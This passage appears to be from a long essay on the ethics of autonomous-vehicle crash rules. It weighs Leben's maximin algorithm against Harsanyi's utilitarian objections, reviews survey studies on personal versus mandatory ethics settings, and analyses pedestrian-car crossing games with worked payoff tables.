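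Keeling also argues that maximin violates the continuity axiom, one of the conditions that expected utility theory places on rational preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity implies that there is some probability ε, possibly tiny, for which they would prefer this gamble to getting B for certain:

A with probability 1 − ε, and C with probability ε

In Harsanyi's example, A is the job in Chicago, B is the job in New York and C is dying in a plane crash. Anyone who would fly to Chicago if the plane were safe enough satisfies the axiom in this case. Someone using maximin never takes the gamble, because its worst outcome is C whenever ε is above zero. In a car crash, under maximin, no benefit to other people, however large, can outweigh even the slightest reduction in the lowest chance of survival.

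According to Daskal (2015) in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed fundamentally about this axiom. Some Rawlsians reject it. *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*, published in *Utilitas*, defends the view that for certain outcomes, no possible gain justifies a gamble that might leave the chooser worse off, however unlikely the loss. Refusing such a gamble seems reasonable for someone with a secure and decent life.

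Rejecting continuity helps Leben much less, because swerving and braking both carry a risk of death. Someone who would not accept any risk of death in exchange for another benefit should want the lowest risk available. For a person equally likely to be any of the five, the risk is 0.206 if the car swerves and 0.762 if it brakes. Rejecting continuity therefore leads back to Harsanyi's answer unless the thick veil hides these probabilities, so the argument depends mostly on that veil.

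### The argument from cooperation

Leben also argues that human moral judgment evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and that the best moral theory is the one that does this most reliably. This defence doesn't depend on what people behind the veil would find rational. On this view, the original position is a useful fiction, and he can make the veil as thick as cooperation requires.

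His main example against utilitarianism is a "repugnant" prisoner's dilemma. Ethan's payoff comes before Sean's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Sean cooperates | Sean defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethan cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1000 |
| **Ethan defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both Ethan and Sean, so they end up with 1 each. Maximising the sum requires Ethan to cooperate while Sean defects, which gives Sean 1,000 and Ethan nothing. Maximin selects mutual cooperation, where both get 2. Since this is the only result that improves on mutual defection for both, Leben concludes that maximin, unlike utilitarianism, solves the cooperation problem.

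The argument is weakest when it moves from this game to traffic. Ethan and Sean can reach a result that is better for both, but the passenger and the pedestrians cannot. Swerving is worse for the passenger and braking is worse for the pedestrians, so neither action is a Pareto improvement on the other. A rule's success at finding mutual gains gives no special reason to follow it where there are none. The proof that led Leben from Maximin+ to leximin doesn't help either. A change that raises someone's chance of survival and lowers nobody's also raises the expected number of survivors, so counting lives passes the same test.

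Leben accepts that his verdicts can look wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions reports his reply that any moral rule produces counterintuitive results if one follows it consistently. In *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Leben describes a case that the philosopher Susan Anderson put to him. A car can either swerve into a crowd and break one leg of each of 50 people, or hit a wall and break both of its passenger's legs. Maximin requires the car to hit the crowd. Leben finds this "crazy" but accepts it. He gives moral intuitions almost no weight as evidence because, he says, so many strong ones have turned out to be false.

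Carroll suggested a compromise between the sum and the minimum. Leben answered that a hybrid would need a third theory to determine when each part applies. That answer seems hasty, because a single formula can give extra weight to the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. One such formula adds up the square roots of the survival chances. On Danaher's street, the total is about 1.89 for braking and 4.08 for swerving, so the car swerves. Leben could fairly ask why the formula should use square roots and not some other function. Engineers have built compromises anyway, and the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses maximin as one term in its cost function.

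Leben also expects utilitarian cars to have fewer collisions in total, but thinks cars following his rule might have fewer fatal ones, a prediction that a simulation could test. He can't mean fewer expected deaths in the same dilemmas, because if both cars use the same survival estimates, the one that maximises expected survivors will, by definition, never choose an action with more expected deaths than the alternative.

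### Small changes in the estimates

In Danaher's example, the maximin choice depends on whether the passenger's chance of surviving a crash into the wall is higher or lower than the pedestrians' 0.05 chance of survival. The table below varies only the passenger's chance.

| Passenger's chance at the wall | Action | Passenger's resulting chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Brake | 0.99 | 1.19 |
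| 0.04 | Brake | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 0.06 | Swerve | 0.06 | 4.02 |
| 0.50 | Swerve | 0.50 | 4.46 |
| 0.98 | Swerve | 0.98 | 4.94 |

When the passenger's estimated chance of surviving a crash into the wall rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the algorithm's verdict changes and expected survivors increase by 2.83. A car would need very good crash data to distinguish those chances for a particular passenger and a particular wall. Without it, random error in the estimates will determine whether the car hits four people.

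A single frail pedestrian can also change the decision. If three of the pedestrians have a 0.05 chance of survival and the fourth, who is elderly, has 0.005, the lowest chance under braking falls below the passenger's 0.01 and the car swerves. Larger groups are more likely to include someone very frail, so group size indirectly affects the decision even though the rule is meant to exclude it.

A designer could reduce the problem by treating chances within, say, 0.05 of each other as tied. Leximin would then compare the chances for the next-worst person, 0.05 against 0.99, and swerve on the original table. The decision would still reverse suddenly, but at the edge of the margin.

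### The incentive to be less protected

The same table shows that extra protection can hurt the person who has it. If a passenger has a 0.04 chance of surviving a crash into the wall, the car hits the pedestrians instead, and the passenger survives with probability 0.99. If the manufacturer strengthens the car and raises the 0.04 to 0.06, the car hits the wall, and the passenger's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.06. Strengthening the car further raises that chance, but never back to 0.99 in this table.

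In *Slate*, Jesse Kirkpatrick raised the same worry about motorcycle helmets. A car that must hit one of two riders will hit the one with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist himself, said he might stop wearing a helmet if he knew cars worked this way. Leben calls this practical worry "just silly". Swerve-or-brake dilemmas are so rare that a helmet will help its wearer far more often than it makes them the target, much as seat belts occasionally injure people but save many more.

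A rough calculation supports him. Kirkpatrick cites a regulator's estimate that helmets reduce fatalities by 22 to 42 percent. Suppose that a helmet reduces the risk of death in a collision by 30 percent, and that in every dilemma the car hits the rider with the helmet and misses the one without. Riding without a helmet would be safer only for someone who faced more than three dilemmas for every seven ordinary collisions. Nobody expects dilemmas to be nearly that common.

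The charge of unfairness is harder to dismiss. Leben objects to words such as "punish" and "target" because the software is meant to choose the path with the best worst outcome, not to hurt anyone. Even so, the rider with the helmet can complain that the car hit her because she took a sensible precaution and the other rider didn't. Leben's last reply is that leximin's results are fair by definition if people in the original position would choose it. That reply depends on the premise that they would, which Harsanyi attacked. Counting lives instead wouldn't satisfy the rider, because that rule would also have the car hit whoever is more likely to survive.

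### Weighting by life-years

A 0.5 chance of survival means something different to a child than to a 90-year-old. One proposal is to multiply each person's chance by the number of quality-adjusted life-years they have left. Health services use this measure to compare treatments by both the length and the quality of the life they preserve. In Leben's example, a person with a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 quality-adjusted life-years left has a weighted value of 15, while a person with a 0.8 chance and 5 years left has a weighted value of 4.

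The weighting is meant to favour people with more life ahead of them, but combined with maximin it can favour those with less. Suppose a car must hit either an older person with 5 years left or a child with 60, and whoever it hits has a 0.05 chance of survival while the other has a 0.99 chance.

| | Older person's expected years | Child's expected years | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit the older person** | 0.25 | 59.4 | 4.7 |
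| **Hit the child** | 4.95 | 3.0 | 56.4 |

The lowest value is 0.25 if the car hits the older person and 3.0 if it hits the child, so a car following maximin steers at the child. Maximin protects the worst-off person, and the older person is worst off by a wide margin because they have so few years left.

An argument in Leben's book could fix this problem. Leben argues that a moral algorithm should compare how much each person gains or loses from an action, not how well off each person ends up. By that measure, the child stands to lose 56.4 expected years and the older person 4.7, so the car hits the older person. The change makes no difference in Danaher's case, because everyone starts with a 0.99 chance of survival. Each pedestrian loses 0.94 if the car brakes and the passenger loses 0.98 if it swerves, so the car still brakes. But if the passenger were gravely ill and started with only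 a 0.30 chance, swerving would lower it by only 0.29, and the car would swerve.

Leben thinks people in the original position could accept weighting by life-years, but he is wary of it. Critics already object to life-year scores in medicine, and he expects public outrage if cars used them. He also worries that the scores come close to ranking people by social value, which the veil should prevent. They would also be hard to use in practice, because a camera can estimate a pedestrian's age but not their medical history. Danaher suggests on Philosophical Disquisitions that people might have to carry devices that broadcast their scores to passing cars.

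## Who sets the rule: car buyers, regulators and the prisoner's dilemma

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller compared a personal ethics setting, where each owner chooses the crash rule for their own car, with a mandatory ethics setting, where the state imposes one rule on all cars. They favoured the mandatory setting because they assumed that buyers would choose cars that protect themselves, and that everyone would be safer if nobody could. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, defends a third arrangement, in which cars have no rule for choosing one life over another.

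### What people approve of and what they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys with 1,928 American residents in total. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Ratings are medians on a scale up to 100 unless marked otherwise in the table.

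| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should a car sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians? | 76% thought this more moral. Rating of 85, where 0 means protecting the passenger at all costs and 100 means minimising deaths |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approval for saving one pedestrian, rising with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative rides with you? | 19 for the car that minimises deaths, 50 for the car that protects its passengers |
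| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among several crash rules | Killing the passenger to save ten received 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was highest for self-driving cars saving ten people, at roughly 33 to 46 |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | 21 with the law, 59 without it |

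Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because participants wanted other people to have cars that keep deaths down but preferred to ride in one that protects its passengers. The fourth study is weaker evidence for this than it looks. According to Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), participants in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* could choose between sacrificing the passenger, protecting the passenger and deciding at random. An even split among the three options would give each about 33 points, so the typical participant was lukewarm about buying the self-sacrificing car but didn't reject it.

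The gap between what people want for all cars and what they would choose for their own was much smaller in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives and 46% would choose that setting for their own car. In Japan, 55% thought all cars should save pedestrians and 57% would choose that for their own. The gap came back when the researchers asked people to imagine that a young relative would often ride with them. The share choosing a car that saves its occupants rose from 23% to 57% in the UK and from 16% to 40% in Japan. When people instead imagined that the relative was often a pedestrian, 50% in the UK and 74% in Japan chose a car that saves pedestrians.

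Martin and colleagues had already objected that Bonnefon's scenarios only put participants inside the car, although every car owner is also a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested this objection in *Autonomous Vehicles*, using three experiments with 300 people each. In the first, some participants read that they were the passenger in a car about to hit ten pedestrians, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten. Everyone then divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course. Those who read only the passenger's side spent about £10,000 less on the car that swerves than on the other, while those who read both sides spent about £30,000 more on it. The second experiment produced similar figures, £6,000 less and £28,000 more. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues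 (2023) also found that imagining both positions affects people's judgments, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts.

A buyer's own car protects or sacrifices them only while they are inside it. When they are on foot, the danger comes from other people's cars. Participants in these experiments who imagined being both passenger and pedestrian were in effect choosing one rule for all cars, so their answers are probably better evidence of how they would vote than of what they would buy.

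People may also be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move it sideways in 99 small steps. A collision was least likely in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They moved it about as far when they imagined riding in it as when it was empty, so they accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves so that a crash would kill fewer others. The shift was small, about two steps each time the ratio of passengers in the two vehicles rose by one. Fewer than half of the 4,104 people recruited passed both comprehension questions, so those who remained may not represent Germans in general.

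### The argument for a mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller imagine that owners can pick either a selfish setting, which puts the occupants first, or a moral one, which minimises total harm. An owner is safer with the selfish setting whatever other owners pick, so it is the dominant strategy. Some owners would be happy with the moral setting if everyone else had it, but they switch once they notice selfish cars around them because they don't want others to take advantage of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all owners end up choosing the selfish setting, which leads to more deaths and puts each of them in more danger than if all had chosen the moral one.

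No owner can solve the problem alone, so Gogoll and Müller want the government to write the moral setting into the industry standard. To decide what that setting should be, they ask, as Harsanyi did, what a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose. Their answer, which Bracanović quotes, is "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

### A toy model

The following toy model uses invented numbers. Each year, Anna has a probability q of riding alone in a car that could save several people by sacrificing her. She also has a probability kq of being one of several people whom someone else's car could save by sacrificing its lone occupant. A harm-minimising car sacrifices its occupant, while a selfish car hits the group and kills everyone in it. The table gives Anna's yearly risk of dying in these cases.

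| | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | q | q + kq |
| **Anna's car is selfish** | 0 | kq |

The selfish setting lowers Anna's risk by q in both columns, so it is her dominant strategy whatever the value of k. Her risk is kq if everyone chooses the selfish setting and q if everyone minimises harm, so she is in a prisoner's dilemma only if k is greater than 1. For example, if q is one in a million and k is 4, her risk is four in a million when everyone is selfish, compared with one in a million when everyone minimises harm.

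Across the whole population, k must average more than 1, because each of these crashes involves one occupant and several other people. If there are always four pedestrians, as on Danaher's street, people are in the pedestrians' position four times as often as in the occupant's. But some people's k may be below 1. Suppose Ben drives to work alone every day and rarely walks near traffic, so his k is 0.5. His risk is q under universal harm minimisation and half that under universal selfishness. Anna therefore has a self-interested reason to support a mandate and Ben has one to oppose it, and coordination cannot make both of them safer. People who never ride in cars would gain most from a mandate, but under personal settings they have none to choose.

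Ben's case is a serious problem for Gogoll and Müller's argument. Harsanyi's choosers don't know their own position because he thought fairness required it. Gogoll and Müller instead treat this ignorance as a fact, on the grounds that nobody can predict their place in a future crash. That's true of any single crash, but people know roughly how much they drive and walk. Ben would accept the mandate only if he ignored what he knows about himself. Asking him to do so is a moral demand, and Gogoll and Müller had hoped to rely on self-interest alone.

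The model also makes it less obvious that moral owners would switch to selfish cars. A harm-minimising car exposes Anna to an extra risk of q whether the cars around her are selfish or not. If she was willing to accept that risk before, she has no new safety reason to switch, although she might still do so out of resentment. If q is tiny, even a mild wish to do the right thing could outweigh it, which would fit the behaviour of Krügel and Uhl's participants.

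The surveys pose a different problem for Gogoll and Müller. People who know they are in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome an authority that makes everyone cooperate, but Bonnefon's participants mostly disliked the idea of a law. Perhaps they were thinking only as passengers and answered as if, like Ben, they had a k below 1. They may also have objected to the government making this kind of decision at all. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations.

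### When a mandate puts buyers off

Nobody has to buy a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could delay their adoption so much that more people die overall, because human drivers would keep crashing in the meantime.

Takaguchi and colleagues found some support for this. Before their survey mentioned crash rules, 74% of the British participants said they were likely to buy a self-driving car in ten years. Only 47% said the same if all such cars had to save their occupants, and the average rating was almost the same as that if all cars had to save the most lives. In Japan, the share fell from 82% to 60% even under the most popular rule, saving pedestrians. Learning that self-driving cars can crash doesn't seem to have caused the drop, because about 77% of the British participants would still buy a car under at least one of the three mandated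 rules, though they disagreed about which one.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of people who switch to self-driving cars could matter. Suppose that 100 people drive, that each human driver causes one unit of deaths, and that each self-driving car causes a tenth as many. If 74 people switch, the total is 26 + 7.4 = 33.4. If only 47 switch, it is 53 + 4.7 = 57.7. With 47 switching, even a crash rule that prevented every death caused by self-driving cars would leave 53, far more than the 33.4 in the first case.

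Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose could save more lives, at least at first. The government could mandate a rule later, once most human-driven cars were off the road. But the researchers didn't directly ask how likely people would be to buy a car if everyone could choose a setting. Someone who would be content if all cars saved the most lives might feel differently about sharing the road with cars that put their own passengers first. The figures also reflect people's intentions ten years ahead, which they may not act on.

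Robotaxi passengers don't buy a car, so the operator chooses the rule unless the law dictates it. The operator has a commercial reason to favour paying passengers. *All things equal*, a study of autonomous-vehicle experts, mentions a Google patent for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk, and suggests that commercial interests were behind it. A passenger who disliked the operator's rule could use another company or drive, but would first have to know the rule.

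### What the mandate should say

Even if the state should choose the rule, harm minimisation might be the wrong choice. Hübner and White raise two objections to Gogoll and Müller's argument. The first is their survival-lottery objection, about killing healthy people for their organs. The second concerns who should count as "affected". Gogoll and Müller leave this open, and consider whether the rule should cover only people in vehicles. Hübner and White reply that an argument from self-interest can't justify any such limit, because someone who could turn out to be anyone, including a customer in a roadside café, just wants as few deaths as possible, wherever they happen. To give the café's customers special protection, Gogoll and Müller would have to appeal to rights or claims that their bargain doesn't generate.

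Defenders of a fixed limit could answer that it may save lives in the long run. If cars never mount the pavement, pedestrians know where they are safe, and other road users can anticipate what a car will do. Hübner and White mention predictability as an advantage of fixed limits. But bystanders' protection would then depend on traffic statistics and would disappear if the limit turned out to cause more deaths, whereas Hübner and White think bystanders are entitled to it regardless.

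It is also unclear whether the public wants a rule that simply minimises deaths. Habla, Kataria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes in spring 2017 for *Should it stay, or swerve?*. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit the rock and kill its passengers or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing, with between one and five people on each side. The researchers asked participants to judge as impartial spectators, which suits a question about a rule for everyone but does not show which car they would buy.

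Participants spared the pedestrians in 78% of their choices. The figure fell to 61% when the pedestrians had crossed on a red light and rose to 89% when they were ten-year-old children. In the basic version, only 24% of participants always saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, while 53% always sacrificed the passengers.

Habla and colleagues used these choices to estimate how the average participant weighed lives. With one pedestrian on the crossing, it took about four passengers to justify swerving. With two pedestrians, it took about five. People seem to attach a large fixed penalty to hitting any pedestrian and then count lives roughly one for one. This is fairly close to Hübner and White's protection for the uninvolved, except that enough passengers can override it. However, the car had to swerve to reach the pedestrians, so it is unclear whether participants were protecting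 pedestrians in particular or just avoiding steering at anybody.

### The ethical knob

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving each owner an "ethical knob", a personal ethics setting that runs from altruist through impartial to egoist. The knob sets how much weight the car gives its occupants' lives compared with other people's.

On Danaher's street, an owner could set the dial quite far towards egoism and the car would still sacrifice them. Swerving lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 0.98 and raises the four pedestrians' chances by 3.76 in total, so the car swerves unless the owner has set it to value the passenger's life at more than about 3.8 times each pedestrian's.

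An owner who sets the dial also takes on responsibility for the result. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that owners might be liable for deaths their setting causes, much as they would be if they had been speeding, and that insurers might charge more for settings other than saving the most lives. In the toy model, the extra charge wouldn't have to be large. Suppose q is one in a million and Anna would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The selfish setting is then worth $10 a year to her. If each crash involves four pedestrians who each value safety as much as she does, her setting imposes a risk on them worth $40 a year. If her insurer charged the full $40, she would be better off minimising harm, so nobody would have to force her to do it.

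Ben would switch too, because being selfish also saves him q, however little he walks, but he would still prefer a world in which everyone is selfish. Very rich owners might pay the $40 and keep the selfish setting, which a mandate wouldn't allow. The charge also depends on courts holding owners liable or a government being willing to tax the selfish setting.

### Having no ethics setting

Bracanović rejects personal settings because most owners would set them selfishly. He accepts that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but he objects to it on Kantian and utilitarian grounds. His Kantian objection is that the state would take a moral decision away from individuals and treat the people it sacrifices merely as means. But a car can sacrifice someone without using them to save anybody, as with Danaher's passenger, so the objection about means doesn't apply to every case.

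Bracanović's other argument addresses utilitarians, who usually oppose killing a hospital visitor for organs because people who heard about it would fear hospitals. He thinks harm-minimising cars would frighten people more, because anyone can be outnumbered on a road, whereas a hospital visitor would have to be a tissue match for several patients there at the time.

But unlike hospital visitors, road users are already in danger, and everyone with a k above 1 is safer under universal harm minimisation than under universal selfishness. Bracanović replies that people may care less about these odds than about making their own decisions and protecting their families. That may be true, but he also says that he aims to compare the cases conceptually, not to predict what people will feel. A utilitarian would need such a prediction before giving up the lives a mandate could save.

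Bracanović also doesn't say what a car with no ethics setting would do when it can't stop, only that it would have no programmed rule for choosing one life over another. The simplest design would brake in its lane every time. On Danaher's street, that car would kill the four pedestrians, and its engineers would know this in advance. They could still say they never compared the passenger with the pedestrians, and for Bracanović that matters morally.

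In the toy model, a car that always brakes in its lane hits the group when the group is ahead and sacrifices its occupant when the wall is ahead. If each happens half the time and every car works this way, Anna's yearly risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 in a million. This is between her risk if every car minimised harm (1 in a million) and her risk if every car were selfish (4 in a million). Bracanović also ranks cars without ethics settings between these two. Ben's risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in a million, which is lower than under a harm-minimising mandate but higher than if every car were selfish.

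## Games in which the pedestrian also chooses

In Danaher's case, the pedestrians are already in the road when the car has to act. If people still on the kerb consider how the car is likely to behave, a crash rule could affect how often the dilemma arises, as well as whom the car hits.

### Chicken at the kerb

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats crossing the road as a version of this game. The post summarises Millard-Ball's article in the *Journal of Planning Education and Research*, printed in 2018. The table below uses invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

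| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −9, −5 | 1, 0 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Like the narrow bridge game, this one has two Nash equilibria: the pedestrian goes and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Local custom seems to influence which one people settle into. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes tourists in Rome who hesitate and then dash across, while residents, who know how local drivers behave, cross calmly.

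According to Millard-Ball, pedestrians on most streets give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or inattentive. With the payoffs in the table, if the driver stops with probability s, stepping out is worth s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−9) = 10s − 9 on average, which is better than waiting only when s is above 0.9. But −9 is much too mild for a serious collision. If being hit were a million times as bad as getting across first is good, s would have to be above 0.999999.

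A car that always yields raises s to 1, which leaves only the right-hand column and makes stepping out the pedestrian's best choice. Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win at chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than lose. An autonomous car can't pose that threat, because everyone knows it will follow the law and brake. He calls the result "pedestrian supremacy". Cars would move slowly through dense city centres, and people might switch to walking and cycling. Planners could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more streets over to pedestrians. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, Millard-Ball also found that this disadvantage in city traffic might put people off autonomous cars.

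The argument relies on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are autonomous. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that people who can't tell may keep waiting until they are sure a car has seen them. The argument also relies on the car having enough room to brake. A pedestrian who expects the car to stop but misjudges the distance creates the kind of emergency in which braking is not enough.

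Millard-Ball's model assumes pedestrians are confident that an autonomous car will stop for them, but there is some evidence that people were less confident than that. In a virtual-reality experiment by Camara (2021), most participants did not expect the autonomous car to stop in some of the scenarios. People who now see robotaxis every day may have learned to expect them to stop.

### Cyclists, fines and a million simulated crossings

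In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) tried to quantify the change. In their game, a cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a vehicle approaches. The cyclist can wait, ride across, or dismount and walk across, and the vehicle can go or stop. The law requires the vehicle to stop only for a cyclist who has dismounted.

The cyclist gets 20 for riding across in front of a stopping vehicle and 15 for walking across. In a collision, the cyclist gets −500 when riding and −400 on foot. A human driver gets −400 for hitting someone on foot and −200 for hitting someone who is riding, because the rider is in the wrong. An autonomous car gets −500 and −300, since Michieli and Badia think society finds a machine's error less acceptable. Like Kauppinen's principle of liability, these payoffs include a judgment about fault.

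Stopping is the autonomous car's dominant strategy, so the cyclist rides across in front of it. But this result comes from how the payoffs were set. Even when the cyclist waits, the car gets 10 for stopping and less for driving on, so it would stay stopped at an empty crossing for as long as a cyclist stood beside it.

The game between a human driver and a cyclist has the same two equilibria as chicken, plus a mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. The cyclist rides with probability 14/221, or about 6.3%, and the driver goes with probability 7/261, or about 2.7%, so they collide in about 0.17% of encounters.

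The mixed equilibrium is hard to believe as a description of traffic, because the cyclist and the driver would both stop and wait for each other in 91% of encounters. It also responds oddly to penalties. If the driver's payoff for hitting the cyclist falls from −200 to −400, the driver is just as likely to go as before, because that probability depends only on the cyclist's payoffs. Instead, the cyclist becomes more careful and rides with probability 14/421.

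Michieli and Badia simulated a million crossings and found that collisions fell as the share of autonomous cars rose. The model almost guaranteed this result, because autonomous cars never hit anyone in this equilibrium. The collision rate is 0.17% times the share of human drivers, or about 0.085% when half the vehicles are autonomous. The comparison between speeds is more informative. Faster traffic caused fewer collisions, since cyclists took fewer risks, but a larger share of the collisions were fatal. The simulation assumed that a collision kills the cyclist about one time in ten at 30 km/h, half the time at 45 km/h and almost always at 70 km/h.

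Experiments give another reason to doubt the equilibrium. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, connected a driving simulator to a virtual-reality room and had 32 driver-pedestrian pairs each meet 40 times at virtual crossings. They told participants to imagine being late for an important meeting but wanting to stay safe. Behaviour varied a lot between pairs. A model based on how people make decisions had 70% less prediction error than a standard equilibrium model at zebra crossings and 67% less at unmarked ones. The drivers were all human, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave in front of a car that always yields.

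Michieli and Badia suggest preventing cyclists and pedestrians from dominating the road by taking away their priority and fining those who cross without waiting their turn. Their second game, between a cyclist and an autonomous car, includes a fine of 15. The cyclist's payoff is listed first.

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist waits** | 18, 10 | 15, 4 |
| **Cyclist walks across** | −500, −400 | 0, 5 |
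| **Cyclist rides across** | −600, −200 | 5, 5 |

Waiting is now the cyclist's dominant strategy, and in the only equilibrium the cyclist waits and the car goes. The payoffs of −400 and −200 for hitting a person could be almost any negative numbers without changing this, because nobody crosses.

Michieli and Badia take the result to show that the new rules work, but the fine alone would not have been enough. In the first game, a cyclist who waited while an autonomous car stopped got 3. If only the fine had changed, riding across would have been worth 20 − 15 = 5, still more than waiting. The cyclist waits because Michieli and Badia also raised the payoff for waiting from 3 to 15, reasoning that waiting is now the correct behaviour. Without that increase, a fine of 18 would have worked if every offender paid it. If the police caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to be more than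 170.

Their third model is the most realistic, because the pedestrian moves first and the car responds. Walking at 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian takes about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide. She compares this with the time the car needs to reach her, with and without braking. Suppose an autonomous car is travelling at 30 km/h and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the rate Michieli and Badia use:

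| Distance to the car | Arrival without braking | Arrival with braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 3.0 s | Not needed | She crosses and the car keeps its speed |
| 20 m | 2.4 s | Stops before reaching her | She crosses and the car brakes |
| 12 m | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | She stays on the pavement |

In the model, a human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and from 20 metres away would reach the pedestrian after about 2.6 seconds even with braking. At that distance, she therefore crosses in front of the autonomous car but waits for the human driver. Pedestrians in the simulations also crossed more often in front of autonomous cars, but this was partly because Michieli and Badia assumed that human drivers average 50 km/h and autonomous cars 30 km/h.

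In this model, a pedestrian with accurate information steps out only if the car can avoid her, so the swerve-or-brake dilemma arises only when a pedestrian is mistaken. When Michieli and Badia let human drivers' reaction times vary, pedestrians assumed too short a reaction time in about 3% of cases, and 0.036% of cases ended in an accident.

### A fleet with two kinds of car

A car that always stops can't deter anyone from stepping out, so some game theorists have considered cars that don't always stop. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) modelled a car and a pedestrian who can signal their intentions only through their positions. The best behaviour for both included a small chance of letting a collision happen. Fox and colleagues took this as a reason to develop other ways of signalling.

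In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, Yoo and Slavkovik (2026) model a fleet in which some cars give priority to outsiders, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and others to their own occupants. They use crimes to motivate the two types. They argue that a car should protect its occupants from carjackers who try to make it stop, and should protect pedestrians from a terrorist who wants to use it as a weapon. The game itself, however, is about a pedestrian crossing illegally in front of a car.

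The vehicle and the pedestrian choose at the same time whether to go or stop. The letters below are Yoo and Slavkovik's, and the numbers are examples that fit their preference orders.

| | Pedestrian | Outsider-protecting car | Occupant-protecting car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go (collision)** | a = −9 | b = −5 | b = −5 |
| **Pedestrian goes, car stops** | c = 1 | d = 0 | d′ = −6 |
| **Pedestrian waits, car goes** | e = 0 | f = 1 | f = 1 |
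| **Both stop** | g = 0 | h = 0 | h′ = −6 |

The preference orders are:

- pedestrian: c > e = g > a
- outsider-protecting car: f > d = h > b
- occupant-protecting car: f > b > d′ = h′

If the pedestrian could tell the types of car apart, her game with the outsider-protecting car would be chicken, with the usual two equilibria. She would wait for the occupant-protecting car, because going is its dominant strategy.

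But she can't tell them apart, so this is a Bayesian game, in which at least one player is unsure of another's payoffs and acts on a belief about them. John Harsanyi, whose case against maximin came up earlier, developed the theory in the late 1960s. Here the pedestrian knows only that a share p of the cars protect outsiders. In equilibrium, her choice is the best one on average given p, and each type of car responds to it in the way that is best for that type.

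Suppose first that the pedestrian waits. Both types of car then go, so stepping out would mean a certain collision and she has no reason to change her mind. This is an equilibrium for any value of p.

Now suppose she steps out. Outsider-protecting cars stop and occupant-protecting cars don't, so her average payoff is

p × c + (1 − p) × a

Stepping out is at least as good as waiting when this is no less than e, which means that p must be at least

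(e − a) / (c − a)

With these numbers, the threshold is (0 + 9) / (1 + 9) = 0.9. This matches the game of chicken because the threshold in both games is the probability that the car stops at which the pedestrian breaks even.

| Share protecting outsiders | Average payoff from stepping out | Equilibria | Collisions if pedestrians step out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.0 | Wait | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0 | Wait, or step out | 10% |
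| 0.95 | 0.5 | Wait, or step out | 5% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | Wait, or step out | 0% |

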